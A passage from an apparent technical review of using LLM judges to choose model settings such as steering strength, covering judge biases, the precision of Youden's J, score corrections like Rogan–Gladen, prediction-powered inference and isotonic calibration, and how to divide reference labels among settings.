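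Some verdicts would have changed anyway. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore subtract the share of verdicts that change when the judge sees the same prompt twice:

excess = share changed by the edit − share changed by repetition

On one of the study's two data sets, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts when it judged the same items again. If an edit changed 12%, its effect would be only the 3 percentage points above that baseline. The study also used a neutral sentence as a control, and found that notes giving an assistant a social identity changed about as many verdicts as a note calling it a software engineer.

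### Which known biases a setting can activate

A judge's bias matters for picking a setting only if the parameter changes whatever triggers it. The published measurements therefore show which biases might matter, and whoever is tuning has to check whether the outputs at the different settings differ in the feature that triggers each one.

Tone is the most directly relevant case for steering, because many steering vectors are meant to change it. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone and found that all the 2026 judges they tested reacted to the tone, no less than the two from 2024. Across their tests of tone and padding, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% to 77%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell from 97% to 84%. Part of this drop may reflect sound judgement, because an emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear. In all their tests, judges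 compared two answers, so the effect could differ when judges score answers one at a time.

Many parameters change the length of answers, and judges differ in whether they overrate or underrate longer ones. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compares judges' preference for longer answers with people's. GPT-4o-mini favoured them by 11.3 points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them by about 2 points less. When Lukassen and colleagues (2026) padded the better answer, all five of their judges switched to the worse one too often. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that several newer reward models, which are trained to score responses, also penalise long answers, apparently because their developers had selected training data to remove the old preference for them. If a higher setting makes answers longer, an older judge may overrate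 it and a newer one may underrate it.

Norman and colleagues report a more reassuring result on length, with a correlation between the difference in length and the verdict that never exceeded 0.011 across their 21 judges. But this correlation does not show whether judges favor longer answers more than people do, and people often prefer them too. GPT-4o-mini has a correlation of just 0.010 despite its large excess in *PRIMEAPE*. Hundia and colleagues used the same judge in their steering study, so a low correlation of this kind would be a poor reason to skip the length plot there.

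Position bias can affect only comparisons, and a tuner can remove most of its effect by showing each pair in both orders. Norman and colleagues measure it as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first answer. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.4 and GPT-5.4 at 8.3. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges on average favoured the first answer for every criterion and language. Among the newer judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the answers changed at most 6 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, compared with 21 and 37 for the two judges from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models may be less prone to position bias, but the two studies also differed in setup. Lukassen and colleagues' judges explained their verdicts, whereas Norman and colleagues suppressed the reasoning of models that normally reason first.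 Position bias affects the choice between settings if the tuner always shows the current best setting first. Close comparisons are the most affected, because the order can decide the verdict.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models. The bias can be large, although it would seem harmless in tuning because the same model writes the outputs at every setting. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used requirements that a program can check. When an output failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if it was their own. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the bias moved models' scores by up to 10 points.

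Self-preference may well vary across settings. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work linking self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Strong steering and high sampling temperatures make a model's text less typical of it. If familiarity causes the preference, a judge from the same family would favour text from mild settings, and this bias would shrink as the parameter rises. No study here measures this directly. The judge's scores alone cannot separate bias from quality because, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) explains, a strong model may choose its own answer because the answer is better. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from another family. Pombal and colleagues found that panels of judges reduce the bias but do not remove it.

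### How precisely the audit measures J

For yes-or-no verdicts, the audit gives a TPR, an FPR and a Youden's J at each setting. Each rate is a proportion, so with separate samples of bad and good outputs the standard error of J is

√( TPR(1 − TPR)/number of bad outputs + FPR(1 − FPR)/number of good outputs )

With a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.2 and 100 outputs of each kind, the standard error of J is √(0.0016 + 0.0016), or about 0.057. The difference in J between two settings has twice the variance, so its standard error is about 0.08. The 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.08, or about 0.16, and smaller changes in J generally go undetected.

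| Labelled outputs per setting | Standard error of the difference in J | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 25 good, 25 bad | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 100 good, 100 bad | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 400 good, 400 bad | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 good, 1,000 bad | 0.025 | 0.05 |

With 100 of each, even a true change of 0.16 would be significant only about half the time. The change has to be about 0.22 for an 80% chance of detection.

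A change in J that the audit misses can make two equally good settings look different. Suppose half the outputs at each of two settings truly have the property, but the TPR falls from 0.8 at one to 0.64 at the other. J then falls from 0.6 to 0.44, and the judged rate falls from 50% to 42%. A tuner who assumes that J is still 0.6 would estimate a true difference of 13 points. A wide interval therefore means that the audit has not ruled out a harmful change, and the tuner should report the interval along with the two values of J.

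The TPR and FPR need to be compared separately between settings. If both rise by 0.1, J stays the same, but the judged rate rises by 10 percentage points whatever the true rate is. With 100 actual positives (for TPR) or 100 actual negatives (for FPR) at each setting, the difference in either rate has a 95% margin of error of about 0.11.

Bad outputs are often rare, so finding enough of them can take many labels. If 5% of outputs are bad, finding 100 bad ones by random sampling takes about 2,000 labels at each setting. Sampling more of the flagged outputs, and weighting the results to correct for this, finds bad outputs faster because about 17% of the outputs this judge flags are bad. But only about 1.3% of the outputs it passes are bad, so its misses remain hard to find and the TPR stays uncertain.

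The formula also assumes independent outputs, but answers to the same prompt tend to share errors, both within a setting and across settings. A bootstrap accounts for this. The tuner draws prompts with all their answers at random with replacement, recalculates the difference in J, repeats this a thousand times or more, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. When the settings share prompts, this interval is often narrower than the one from the formula.

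### Why overall agreement misleads

Many validations of judges report a single figure for agreement with people, which can be high or low for reasons unrelated to the choice of setting. A constant bias doesn't affect correlation. On the Brazilian essays, all 12 of Sunkavalli's judges had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their average scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. A judge can also have a moderate correlation while its bias drifts.

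Percent agreement depends on the mix of cases. Norman and colleagues recommend Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance, but the chance rate they give, about one third, would still leave a kappa of 0.77. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because their percentage leaves out comparisons that people called a tie. Their warning that a judge's rank can change between benchmarks is better supported. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, whose labels reflect correctness instead of preference. A good result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge will score a tuner's own outputs.

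Another drawback of kappa for tuning, as Collot and colleagues point out, is that it depends on how common the property is. A judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 has a kappa of 0.60 when half the outputs have the property and 0.35 when a tenth do. If the parameter changes the true rate, kappa changes even when the judge's error rates don't, while J stays at 0.6.

An overall figure for judge accuracy is most misleading for best-of-N. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Eddie Landesberg had GPT-5 score four Llama responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. The overall correlation between these scores and the reference scores that came with the data was 0.47. It fell to 0.27 after he removed each prompt's average, which left only the differences between responses to the same prompt. The judge's choices captured 21.0% of the gain that perfect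 choices would have brought over random ones, a measure Landesberg calls recovery. The judge found the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random pick.

Differences between prompts accounted for most of the variation in scores (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference). Some prompts get poor answers from every candidate, and a judge that gives all of those answers low scores can correlate fairly well with the reference without helping to choose among the candidates. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs were tied. If four responses are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, a random choice among them has an expected value of 0.74. In a test on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per response broke many of the ties, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

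Landesberg also tested five other judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts. Four of them had higher recovery than GPT-5, but for all five the correlation within prompts was lower than the overall correlation.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
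| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Easy cases inflate the overall figure as well. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the good responses. Similarly, if a steering audit pools outputs from strength 4 with gibberish from strength 10, the judge will agree well with the experts, but this reveals little about their agreement at strengths 4 and 5. It is more useful to take outputs for the same prompt at two nearby settings and compare the judge's difference in score with the experts' difference. For choosing a steering strength, a weak correlation between these differences is tolerable because random errors average out over prompts, but the judge's average difference has to match the experts'. Best-of-N makes a separate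 choice for every prompt, so the correlation has to be high.

Asking the judge to compare two responses directly can recover some of the information lost to ties. In a matched audit of 7,000 pairs, where the judge had to choose the better response, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad response, which inflates the recovery figures. Comparisons did worse than separate scores in a stricter test, where the judge compared every pair among four responses. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores on 100 prompts, and GPT-5's was 68.6% and 79.8% on 40 prompts. Comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, but the results justify testing both formats at the N the tuner intends to use.

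## Correcting judge scores with reference labels

Reference labels can be used to correct a judge's scores, commonly in one of three ways. Rogan–Gladen adjusts the score using the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates, prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge's average error on a labelled sample, and isotonic calibration replaces each score with the typical reference value for outputs with that score. All three work when the labels come from the setting whose score needs correcting. Because labels are expensive, tuners may label outputs at only one setting and reuse the correction at the others, but this can be worse than leaving the scores uncorrected.

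Suppose 60% of outputs truly pass some check at an old setting and 65% do at a new one. The judge's TPR is 0.8 at both, but its FPR rises from 0.2 to 0.3, perhaps because the new setting's failures are more fluent. Youden's J therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the judged rates are

old: 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 56%

new: 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 62.5%

The judge reports a gain of 6.5 points when the true gain is 5, an error of 1.5 points.

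### Rogan–Gladen: inverting the error rates

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The judged rate equals FPR + J × true rate, so solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judged rate − FPR) / J

The tuner labels a sample, estimates the TPR and FPR from it, has the judge score a much larger set, and puts the three numbers into the formula. With each setting's own error rates, the formula gives the correct values for the example, (0.56 − 0.2)/0.6 = 60% and (0.625 − 0.3)/0.5 = 65%.

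Dividing by J also magnifies the sampling noise. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the estimate, from which the standard error is

√( q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ) / J

Here q is the judged rate on n outputs, p is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and passes. With 2,000 judged outputs and 200 random labels at the new setting (70 failures and 130 passes), the standard error is 6.3 points. The tuner could instead ignore the judge and use the share of passes among the 200 labels, which has a standard error of 3.4 points.

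So Rogan–Gladen is a poor choice for a setting that already has its own random labels. It appeals to tuners because TPR and FPR describe the judge and may stay the same from one setting to the next. If they do, the correction remains valid even when the true pass rate changes, as Lee and colleagues stress.

### What happens when the error rates have changed

Suppose the tuner has labels only from the old setting and uses the old error rates to correct the new setting's score. The corrected estimate is (0.625 − 0.2)/0.6, or 70.8%, but the true value is 65%. The estimated gain is 10.8 points, more than twice the true gain of 5. The error in the gain is therefore 5.8 points, compared with 1.5 without the correction.

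The general error follows from a few lines of algebra. Write p for the true rate at the new setting. The judged rate there is

TPR_new × p + FPR_new × (1 − p)

Writing each new error rate as the old one plus a change turns this into

judged rate = FPR_old + J_old × p + δ

with δ = (TPR_new − TPR_old) × p + (FPR_new − FPR_old) × (1 − p)

The term δ is the part of the new judged rate that comes from the change in the judge's error rates. Rogan–Gladen with the old rates subtracts FPR_old and divides by J_old, which leaves

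estimate = p + δ / J_old

In the example δ is 0.1 × 0.35, or 3.5 points, and dividing by 0.6 gives the error of 5.8 points.

Li derives this result for successive versions of an AI agent, along with the error of the uncorrected comparison:

error in the judged gain = δ − (1 − J_old) × true gain

Here that is 3.5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1.5 points. An imperfect judge shrinks true differences, and in this case the shrinkage offset most of δ. The correction removes the shrinkage and enlarges the remaining error. When two settings are equally good, there is no shrinkage to remove, so the correction only increases the error from δ to δ/J_old. Neighbouring settings are usually almost equally good.

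The judge can also get the direction of a change wrong. If the new setting's true pass rate is only 55%, its judged rate is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 57.5%, which is 1.5 points higher than the old setting's judged rate even though the true rate fell by 5 points. Correcting with the old error rates raises the apparent gain to 2.5 points. At these error rates, any new setting with a true pass rate above 52% looks better than the old one.

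Reusing the old rates could not have fixed this, because the Rogan–Gladen formula applies the same increasing linear function to every setting's judged rate. This widens the gaps between settings but never changes their order. A shared correction therefore doesn't help a tuner who only wants the best setting, and it gives a tuner who needs the level the right answer only if δ is close to zero.

### Prediction-powered inference: adding a labelled correction

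Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from random labels at the setting in question and uses the judge to make them more precise. In the form that Fiedler uses, the estimate is

mean label + λ × (judged rate on all outputs − judged rate on labelled outputs)

With λ = 1 this is the original PPI, which subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled outputs from the judged rate on all outputs. PPI++, a later version, sets λ to minimize the variance. For a yes-or-no judge with far more judged than labelled outputs, the best λ is about J × p(1 − p)/(q(1 − q)).

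Suppose the tuner labels 200 outputs from the new setting and finds that 66% pass. The judge passes 64% of the same outputs and 62.5% of the large set, so the labelled sample seems to contain slightly too many good outputs. With λ = 0.44, PPI++ lowers the estimate from 66% to 65.3%.

The correction is right on average whatever errors the judge makes, because the bracketed term averages zero in a random sample. The judge's quality affects only the precision. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the PPI++ estimate approaches one based on the labels alone.

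Fiedler also shows that Rogan–Gladen is the same formula with λ = 1/J. The four estimates below all use 200 labels and 2,000 other judged outputs from the new setting.

| Estimate | λ | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 3.4 |
| PPI++ | 0.44 | 3.0 |
| PPI | 1 | 3.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2 | 6.3 |

The ordinary version of PPI is slightly worse here than ignoring the judge, and even the tuned version helps only a little. PPI++ does not solve the problem of shared labels either, so it needs labels from every setting it corrects. Estimating the new setting's pass rate from the old setting's labels requires λ = 1/J, which turns the method back into Rogan–Gladen, with the same error δ/J.

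### Isotonic calibration and Causal Judge Evaluation

Many judges give scores instead of verdicts, and turning those scores into passes and fails discards information. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (CJE), keep the scores and learn what each one is worth. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect reference labels for a random sample of outputs from one configuration.
2. Fit a curve that predicts the label from the judge's score and never falls as the score rises. This is isotonic regression.
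3. Apply the curve to the judge's scores on all outputs and take the average.
4. Add the average difference between labels and predictions on the labelled outputs. The prediction for each of these comes from a curve fitted without it.

Suppose outputs with scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 have average labels of 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. Isotonic regression's predictions can't decrease as scores increase, so it merges the groups with scores of 6 and 7 and, if they are the same size, predicts 0.55 for both. Merging leaves the overall average unchanged. An optional first stage combines the score with another feature, such as response length, so that long and short answers with the same score can get different predictions.

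Landesberg and Narayan compute confidence intervals by resampling the prompts and refitting the curve about 2,000 times, because a curve fitted to few labels is uncertain. Their intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals computed as if raw judge scores were the truth never contained the true value in 50 runs.

Reusing an isotonic curve at a new setting requires outputs with the same judge score to be equally good on average at both settings, whereas Rogan–Gladen requires the judge to pass good outputs at the same rate at both settings, and bad outputs likewise. In the example, the judge gives only two scores, pass and fail. At the old setting, 85.7% of the outputs it passes and 27.3% of those it fails are truly good. Applying these values to the judge's verdicts at the new setting gives an estimate that 63.8% of outputs there are good.

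| Correction | Estimated gain if the truth is +5 | Estimated gain if the truth is −5 | Condition for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +6.5 | +1.5 | No judge error, or errors that cancel |
| Rogan–Gladen, old labels | +10.8 | +2.5 | Same TPR and FPR at both settings |
| Isotonic, old labels | +3.8 | +0.9 | Outputs with the same score are equally good at both settings |
| Any of the three, labels from each setting | +5 | −5 | Labels from a random sample at each setting (correct on average) |

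The isotonic curve gave the closest estimate of the true 5-point gain, but only because two errors offset each other. If the FPR had stayed at 0.2, the judged rate at the new setting would have been 59%. Rogan–Gladen would then have given a gain of exactly 5 points, and the curve only 1.8. A better setting produces more good outputs, so a larger share of the outputs the judge passes are good, and a curve fitted at the old setting does not account for this.

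Landesberg and Narayan saw the same effect with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The true win rate in their test set was about 51%. When they calibrated on samples with win rates of 30% or 70%, the isotonic estimates were still 14 points too low or too high, so most of the mismatch remained. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. When the win rates matched, isotonic calibration had a typical error of 0.9 points, compared with 3.2 for Rogan–Gladen. That comparison somewhat favors isotonic calibration, because a method that preserves the average of its labels will do well on a test set with the same average, even with a poor judge. The averages are less likely to match in tuning, where the purpose of changing settings is to change the average.

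Response length is one of many features that can distort a score. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects for many features at once with CallM, a method based on multicalibration. The judge outputs a probability that people will prefer the first of two answers. Multicalibration adjusts these probabilities until they match people's choices on average within every group considered, such as pairs whose first answer is longer, and within each band of confidence. CallM works from a numerical representation of the text, so it can also reduce biases that nobody has named. The paper proves a limit on the remaining bias, which is tighter when the user names the group. In tuning, this correction would help if a new setting changed only the mix of groups, for example by producing more long answers. If the judge's errors within the groups also change, the tuner needs labels from the new setting.

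### How shared corrections performed on real judges

Fiedler tested shared corrections on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct choice. The answer key supplied the reference labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. Qwen was treated as the current model, which had labels, and Gemma 3 as a challenger, which had none. The shared Rogan–Gladen correction therefore applied each judge's error rates on Qwen to both models. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split evenly between the models.

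The table shows Youden's J for each model's answers and the estimated difference in accuracy, Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5, in percentage points.

| Subject | Judge | J, Gemma 3 | J, Qwen 2.5 | True difference | Uncorrected | Shared Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
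| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 | 0.49 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.43 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 |

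In all eight rows, the shared correction was further from the truth than no correction. PPI++ was closer to the truth than the shared correction in seven of them. For the same number of labels, splitting them between the two models was nearly always better than using them all on one.

The sign reversal occurred in biology. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points better, but both judges scored it more than 11 points lower, and the shared correction widened this false gap to 33 points with Mistral Large as the judge. The 95% confidence intervals for all these judge-based estimates lay entirely below zero, so a tuner would have confidently chosen the worse model. Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates for each model avoided this confident mistake, but its interval with Mistral Large ran from −63 to +53 points.

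PPI++ got the direction of the gap right in biology but overestimated its size. Its interval missed the true value with Mistral Large as the judge and only just included it with Gemma 4 31B. J is so low for Gemma 3 that the method relies almost entirely on the labels, and the calibration questions may have favoured Gemma 3 by chance. Both judges used the same split of the questions, so the two overestimates are not independent evidence against the method.

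In maths, the confidence interval for the difference in J between the two models included zero for both judges. Yet with Mistral Large as the judge, the TPR was 6 points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, and the FPR was 6 points higher. Fiedler calculates, using the same relation as δ/J, that these differences explain 5.4 of the 7.3 points by which the shared correction underrated Gemma 3. He therefore considers an interval that includes zero necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration.

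Some uncorrected comparisons were right only by luck. In law, Mistral Large's scores put the two models' accuracies at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The comparison was still right because the two errors were nearly equal and almost cancelled in the difference. But a release rule with a minimum accuracy of, say, 50% would have wrongly passed both models.

Li's study is closer to tuning because it compares successive versions of coding agents instead of unrelated models. It covers 35 public configurations of mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a language model fix software bugs, on 250 issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The reference labels come from the software's own tests. Three judges (GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash) saw each issue and the proposed fix, but not the test results. A service outage interrupted a fourth judge, Claude Opus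 5.5. Li chose 20 pairs of versions before collecting the main verdicts, giving 60 comparisons across the three judges.

In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's errors changed detectably between the two versions. By the same standard, about 1% of comparisons showed a change in simulations of judges whose errors did not depend on the version. Without correction, the judge scores gave a difference between versions that was off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's scores with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse.

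Changing error rates explain only part of that increase. The correction also magnified ordinary sampling noise because the judges were weak, with a median Youden's J between 0.19 and 0.38. In the simulations with constant error rates, it made the average error about 1.7 times as large. The real increase was more than fivefold, which noise alone would not produce. On the data Claude Opus 5.5 judged, the error grew only from 3.5 to 5.2 points, so the damage varies a good deal between judges.

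The uncorrected verdicts led to fewer wrong decisions than these figures suggest. In 49 of the 60 comparisons, the judge and the tests supported the same decision about whether the new version was better. In eight others, the judge's verdicts showed an improvement that the tests could not establish. For instance, one update to a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent lowered its test score by 0.4 points, but its scores from two judges rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points. In this data set, no judge confidently reversed a difference that the tests had established, although one did in the customer-service data from the same study.

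The direction of the error is a greater concern for tuning, because all three judges accepted failed fixes more often when they came from stronger agents. An agent's success rate had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with its false acceptance rate relative to other agents on the same issues. A later check with eight configurations from another agent family found the same pattern. If better settings also produce more convincing failures, δ will tend to be positive for them and the judge will overstate improvements. Li's data cannot show that this happens when only one parameter changes, since the agents differ in many ways.

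The tests are also imperfect, so some apparent judge errors may be errors in the reference labels. A separate model reviewed a sample of fixes that failed the tests but that most judges accepted, and it disagreed with the test result in 23% of cases. It did not disagree more often for stronger agents, which makes it less likely that faulty tests explain the pattern.

### Reusing an audited calibration or labelling every setting

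Because a calibration can fail on a new configuration, Landesberg and Narayan test it on each one. For each new configuration (they call it a policy), the tuner collects 50 to 200 labels and computes the average residual, the label minus the calibrated prediction. If the average differs significantly from zero, the tuner recalibrates or makes no claim about that policy's level. Otherwise, the tuner reuses the calibration.

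They tried this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts with five policies. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano. The calibration from the base policy passed the residual test on three of the four other policies. It failed on the unhelpful one, where the average residual was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning the calibrated judge overrated the answers.

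CJE put 99% of policy pairs in the right order using reference labels for 5% of the base policy's outputs, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Across all label budgets and sample sizes, it ordered 94% of pairs correctly, compared with 91% for raw judge scores. Calibration improved the estimated score levels much more than the ordering, reducing the typical error from 8.3 to about 2.5 points. Raw scores therefore already provided most of the benefit for choosing the best setting.

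The reference in this experiment was another language model, GPT-5, so the results show that a cheap judge can learn to predict an expensive one. A bias that both models shared, such as a preference for the same style, would not appear in the residuals. Landesberg and Narayan also tested CJE on programming tasks, with labels from executed tests. When at least a tenth of the outputs had labels, calibration reduced the typical error by 32–84% for policies that passed the audit. The audit also detected that GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code by 6.5 points.

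A passed audit is stronger evidence against large errors than against small ones. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 20 points, a test with 100 labels has an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 5.6 points. For the same chance of detection, the error must be about 8 points with 50 labels and about 4 with 200. Such a test easily detects an error of 31 points but will often miss the errors of 2 or 3 points that decide between neighbouring settings, so passing it does not show that these smaller errors are absent.

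The audit also reduces the saving, because it needs labels from every setting. Using those labels only for a yes-or-no test makes little sense. Adding the average residual to the calibrated score, whether or not it is significant, gives an estimate that is right on average at that setting. This is prediction-powered inference with a calibrated score in place of the raw one. Landesberg and Narayan mention the adjustment but by default prefer to recalibrate or make no claim, since it corrects only the average, not the scores of individual outputs. The tuner usually needs only the average to choose a setting.

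Reusing error rates is therefore reasonable for screening many settings early, when the differences are large and a later stage will catch mistakes. There is a stronger case for labelling current outputs at each setting when making the final choice between close candidates. Fiedler warns that in a near-tie even a small remaining bias can make one option look better without good reason, and Li concludes that reused error rates are particularly unreliable for close comparisons. Approving a setting under a strict limit also calls for labels from that setting, and certification tests need further safeguards.

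### How many labels a judge can save

A judge can make a given number of labels more precise, but only up to a point. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), whom Li cites, showed that prediction-powered inference can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's output and the reference label. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 labels worth at most 133, a correlation of 0.7 makes them worth about 196, and a correlation of 0.9 about 526. More judge calls bring the tuner closer to the limit but never past it.

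For a yes-or-no judge, ρ equals J × √(p(1 − p)/(q(1 − q))). In the example, ρ is 0.49 at the new setting, so 200 labels can be worth at most about 264. The limit is tighter when the property is rare. If 5% of outputs are bad, a judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 has a correlation of only 0.31 with the labels, so 100 labels are worth at most 111.

Comparing two settings usually saves fewer labels than estimating one. The correlation that counts is now between the judged difference and the true difference on the same prompt. Two versions of a system tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts, so there are few true differences for the judge to detect. Li shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the gain in effective labels for a comparison is the gain for a single setting multiplied by

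(1 − r) / (1 − rₑ)

where r is the correlation between the two versions' true results across prompts and rₑ is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. With r = 0.6 and rₑ = 0.2, the gain is half as large.

The measured gains were small. With 80 labelled tasks per pair, Li's 95% intervals for the coding agents averaged 14.9 points wide from the test results alone and 14.2 points with PPI++, about 5% narrower. Ordinary PPI widened them to 19.8 points. On a set of web-browsing agents with expert labels, PPI++ narrowed the intervals by 13%. With a single judge, 100 labels could be as informative as at most 108 labels used alone when comparing coding agents. Averaging the three judges' verdicts raised that limit to about 115.

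The fourteenfold saving in CJE is consistent with this limit because it is measured against the cost of labelling every output of every policy. The limit compares a judge plus some labels with the same number of labels alone. A modest random sample of labels would also have cost much less than labelling everything.

### Dividing the labels among settings

The tuner can often save more labels by using the same prompts at both settings than by adding a judge. Suppose the tuner wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points. With separate prompts for each setting and pass rates of 60% and 65%, the tuner would need about 1,470 labels at each setting. If the tuner instead uses the same prompts at both settings, and the results differ on a quarter of them, Li's formula for future tasks gives about 778 prompts labeled at both settings, or 613 with a judge whose paired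 correlation is 0.46.

Concentrating labels on the leading candidates also helps. Splitting 600 labels among three finalists gives each 200 labels and a standard error of 3.4 points, compared with 60 labels and about 6 points if they are split among ten settings. Keeping a few labels for settings that the judge ranked low is still worthwhile, because a bias that varies by setting may have put a good one there. Finalists that share prompts get equal numbers of labels. If they cannot share prompts, the settings where the judge's errors vary more should get more labels.

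Within a setting, it is hard to improve on a simple random sample. When Li sampled more of the tasks on which the judge gave the two versions different verdicts, the intervals were 15.0 points wide, slightly wider than with a random sample. For Rogan–Gladen, Lee and colleagues derive the best way to divide the labelled sample between truly good and truly bad outputs, using a pilot sample of about ten of each to estimate the judge's error rates. Their variance formula implies that if the judge is equally reliable on both kinds, the best division matches their natural shares, which a random sample gives on average. Another division helps mainly when the judge is much less reliable on one kind.

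The tuner also has to divide money between labels and judge calls. Landesberg and Narayan split the variance of an estimate into a part that comes from having few labels and a part that comes from having few judged outputs. The budget is well divided when labels' share of the spending equals their share of the variance. If their share of the variance is larger, more money should go to labels. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment with 5% of outputs labelled, the part from having few labels was over half of the variance, but labels cost $0.55 and judge calls $3.50, so by their rule the experiment should have spent more on labels.

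## Choosing a steering strength

Stronger steering tends to raise a judge's score for behaviour and lower its score for text quality, so the best strength depends on how the tuner combines the two scores. It also depends on how the judge scores the damaged text that strong steering produces.

### Why too much steering ruins the text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse how steering changes these probabilities in a simplified model. In it, each concept is a separate set of tokens, and the model has learned the frequencies in its training data perfectly. Their definitions imply that steering with strength α multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM) and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

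steered probability ∝ original probability × e^(αM)

M measures how closely a token is tied to the concept. It is the token's average log probability after texts that show the concept, minus the same average after texts that don't.

Suppose a model steered towards joy has three tokens to choose from: "the" (M = 0), "happy" (M = 1) and "ecstatic" (M = 2).

| Strength | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joyful tokens |
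|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% | 99.6% |

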